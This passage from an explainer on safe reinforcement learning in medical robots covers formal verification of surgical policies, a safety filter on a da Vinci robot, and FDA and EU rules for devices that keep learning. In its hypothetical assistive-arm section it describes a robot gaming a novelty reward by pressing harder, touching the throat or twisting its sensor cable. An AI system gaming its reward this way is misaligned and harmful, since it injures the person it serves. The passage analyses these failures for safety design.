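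A surgical robot could still practise out of curiosity in a simulator and then operate with a frozen policy, if the simulator were good enough. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that compared the same surgical task in simulation and on a real robot. Success rates on the real robot ranged from 50 percentage points lower than in simulation to 10 points higher. Health Data Management's *Johns Hopkins tests surgical robots in simulated operating rooms* (2026) describes digital copies of operating rooms that researchers use to see how a robot handles unfamiliar situations before it enters a real operating room.

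### Keeping a tool away from the spine

Even with a clear task, a surgical robot can learn to go where it shouldn't. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (Pore, Corsi and colleagues, 2021) studied an early example in simulation. To remove a tumour from a kidney, a surgeon first has to pull aside the fat that covers it. The simulated robot had to move its gripper to the fat near the tumour, grasp the fat and lift it out of the way.

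At each step, the agent could move the gripper half a millimetre in either direction along each of three axes, or keep it still. It knew whether the gripper was open, where it was and how far it had to go. Its reward was

$$r = \begin{cases} -k\,d_{\text{tumour}} - 0.5 - c & \text{before grasping} \\ -k\,d_{\text{target}} - c & \text{after grasping} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance still to travel and $k$ scales it so that $kd$ stays between 0 and 0.5. The penalty $c$ is 1 if the gripper leaves a safe region or the robot's arm touches an organ, and 0 otherwise. The researchers drew the safe region to keep the gripper away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. They ignored contact with soft tissue close to the tumour.

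This penalty discourages collisions but does not rule them out. The agent loses at least 0.5 for every step before grasping, so a shortcut that removes three steps saves it at least 1.5, ignoring the discount. If the shortcut involves one step of contact with the spine, the agent loses 1 for the contact and still ends with a higher total reward. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safety-Aware Haptic Shared Control in Surgical Robotics* (2026) makes the general point that penalties make safety one aim among others and do not enforce a limit.

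Pore and colleagues therefore used formal verification to check what the trained network would do near each boundary. They wrote 11 rules, each for one boundary in one phase of the task. A rule has the form

$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; y_{\text{unsafe}} < y_{\text{other}}$$

where $X$ is a range of situations near the boundary, $y_{\text{unsafe}}$ is the network's score for moving across it, and $y_{\text{other}}$ is its score for some other action. The program calculates bounds on both scores and splits the range wherever they overlap, as in the braking example.

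The result is a violation rate, the share of the range in which the network ranks the forbidden move first. The table compares a policy trained with the penalty, the same policy halfway through training, and one trained without the penalty.

| Boundary | With penalty | With penalty, half trained | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the spine, before grasping | 24.4% | 32.0% | 91.4% |
| Lower limit of the third axis, before grasping | 9.4% | 0% | 61.5% |
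| Lower limit of the second axis, after grasping | 0% | 81.2% | 75.0% |
| Average of all 11 rules | 3.1% | 39.3% | 27.0% |

The penalty made the finished policy much safer, and the robot still exposed just over 40% of the tumour on average, as it did without the penalty. But the average violation rate of 3.1% is misleading, because all the remaining violations involved two boundaries, one of which protected the spine. The half-trained policy broke the safety rules more often than the policy trained without the penalty, so a robot that is still learning safety rules can be more dangerous than one that was never taught any.

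The researchers also trained policies with only some of the rules. One policy perfectly obeyed the three rules it was trained on but broke another, which it hadn't been trained on, in 100% of the range. They suspect that avoiding some boundaries pushed the robot towards others. A designer who leaves a danger out of the rules may therefore make it more likely.

Pore and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of breaking a rule, but this holds only if the robot does not spend more time in the part of the range where it breaks the rule than elsewhere. In 1,000 simulated attempts, it rarely entered that part. A patient with unusual anatomy, or a sensor that gave the wrong position for the gripper, could make it go there more often.

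### From the kidney to the colon, and a real robot

Some of the same researchers later used verification to choose between policies. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robots to steer a camera through a colon. The agent received the image as a grid of 16 brightness values. A bright patch meant the wall was close, so the researchers wrote four rules against steering towards a bright edge of the image.

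They compared ordinary RL with a version that limited contact with the wall, and verified the best 300 policies from each. None of the ordinary policies obeyed all four rules, and only three of the limited-contact policies did. Both methods reached the end of the colon every time, so task completion alone gave no reason to prefer the three safe policies. In one case, changing a single brightness value by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, turned a safe choice into a dangerous one.

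Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, took a different approach and put a filter between the policy and a real da Vinci research robot. People mark out a forbidden zone, and the filter changes the policy's commands as little as it can while keeping the tool outside. In a simplified form, if $d$ is the distance to the zone, the filter requires

$$\dot{d} \ge -\gamma\, d$$

where $\dot{d}$ is how fast the distance is changing and $\gamma$ sets how cautious the filter is. With $\gamma = 5$ per second, the tool may approach at up to 100 millimetres per second from 20 millimetres away, but only 10 millimetres per second from 2 millimetres away. At the edge of the zone it may not approach at all. The full version leaves an extra margin for errors in the model that predicts how the robot will move.

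The researchers placed a forbidden zone between the robot and a needle or piece of gauze it had to pick up. Without the filter, a policy trained by reinforcement learning entered the zone in all ten trials, but with the filter it never did. The filter was less reliable in simulation, where one policy trained by imitation still entered the zone in 18% of runs. The mathematical guarantee depends on the model's errors staying within the margin the researchers measured. The zones were also fixed shapes whose position the robot already knew, whereas a real blood vessel moves when the patient breathes or the surgeon pulls on nearby tissue.

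*Learning-Based Adaptive Control for Surgical Robotic Exposure Task on Deformable Tissues* (2026) also studied moving tissue aside, and its method completed most of its trials. It measured how much force the robot needed, which the 2021 reward did not include. Such precautions are still unusual. Shahid and colleagues found explicit safety constraints, formal verification or tests aligned with regulations in fewer than 3% of applied studies.

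### A hypothetical arm rewarded for new forces

Suppose an assistive arm feeds its owner, helps them dress and wipes their face. It keeps learning at home, and its designers reward it for unfamiliar contact so that it gets better at handling different bodies and clothes. No one has reported building such a robot, but *Learning tactile skills through curious exploration* proposes similar exploration as a way to learn skills that depend on touch.

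A sensor in the wrist measures force. The program sorts each contact by body part and by force, rounded to the nearest newton. It then applies the simple novelty reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to the $n$th contact of the same kind.

The arm's daily work consists of gentle contact, so such contact soon earns little reward. After 10,000 touches of 2 newtons on the forearm, another one earns 0.01, while the first push of 12 newtons earns 1, or 100 times as much. The arm can therefore learn to press hard without any reward for hurting people, once gentle touches earn so little.

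The arm could also earn a high reward from a light touch somewhere it seldom goes, such as the throat or an eyelid. A limit on force would not prevent this. If the arm startled its owner, the owner might push back differently each time, producing new readings that would keep rewarding the arm, as the noisy television does.

A faulty sensor would change what the arm learns, depending on the fault. If the sensor reads 5 newtons too low, the arm has to press with 13 newtons to get a new reading of 8. With the same fault, a program that stops the arm at a reading of 10 newtons would let it press with 15. Shahid and colleagues mention a robotic ultrasound study that set its limit at 10 newtons, but they warn that such limits apply only to the task they were set for.

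If the readings jump at random between 1 and 20 newtons, 10,000 contacts with the forearm spread over 20 categories, and the arm receives a reward of about 0.045 for the next contact. This is four and a half times the reward for the familiar gentle touch with a working sensor. An arm that could cause the jumps by twisting its cable could increase its reward by doing so. But the reward would keep shrinking because the program has a limited number of categories.

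If the force sensor is stuck at zero, the arm gets no reward for pressing hard, because every force gives the same reading. Any protection that relies on the reading also stops working. The arm could then hurt its owner during an ordinary meal because it could not detect that the spoon had hit a tooth.

| Behaviour or fault | Protection that would catch it | Why a simpler one might fail |
|---|---|---|
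| Pressing harder to get a new reading | A force limit outside the learned policy | A penalty can be smaller than the reward for novelty |
| Lightly touching the throat or eyes | A forbidden zone that follows the person's head | A force limit allows light contact |
| Startling the owner | Switching off the novelty reward when a person is within reach | Each touch may be gentle and in a permitted place |
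| Pressing too hard because the sensor reads low | A coupling that gives way mechanically at a set force | Software limits rely on the wrong reading |
| Twisting the cable | A guard over the cable, and a comparison with the force estimated from the motors | The readings may all look plausible |
| Sensor stuck at zero | A test against a known weight before each meal | A steady zero looks like no contact |

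Switching off the novelty reward near people would remove the incentive for the first three behaviours, but not the habits. An arm that had learned on a dummy that hard pushes earn reward would still push hard when used on a person, at least until further training changed the policy. Its designers would need to retrain it on a task reward that includes comfort, then stop it from learning further. *Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* added the force at the tip of a simulated guidewire to a reward for reaching a target, so its robot had a set task, unlike this arm.

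### Medical devices that change after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new review before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed an exception for changes described in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits this plan when it first applies. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes later without applying again.

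In its guidance for devices with AI, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device describe each change, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce it, and assess the benefits and risks. The changes should be few and specific enough to test, and they have to keep the device within its intended use.

The guidance does not exclude robots that keep learning. A plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically, and changes that differ from one device to another. For example, the maker of a feeding arm could propose that it adjust its approach speed to each user, between 5 and 15 centimetres per second. The arm would be tested after every adjustment and would return to the old setting if it failed. The maker would be very unlikely to get approval for "new behaviours that produce unfamiliar forces", because nobody could say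 in advance which tests those behaviours would have to pass.

Curiosity would fit the American rules better if manufacturers used it to develop new versions. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a similar process that did not rely on curiosity. Researchers improved a policy for steering an endoscope over several generations, then froze the resulting policies and tested them on six pig windpipes. A manufacturer could include such a cycle in its plan if it could specify what each generation was meant to improve and how well that generation had to perform. The law also lets the FDA require the manufacturer to notify the agency when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

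Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, independent organisations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices. Once a notified body has certified a device's technical documentation, the manufacturer needs that body's approval for any change that could affect safety or performance. The regulation has no general equivalent of the American plan, although the AI Act separately recognises changes that a provider has specified in advance.

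In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the medical device rules to let manufacturers agree such plans with their notified bodies. The European Parliament and the member states must approve a proposal like this before it becomes law. *Embodied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that existing regulations were not designed for autonomous systems that adapt continuously. Under the current European rules, a hospital robot that changed its own policy every night could need a new approval each time the change might affect a patient's safety.
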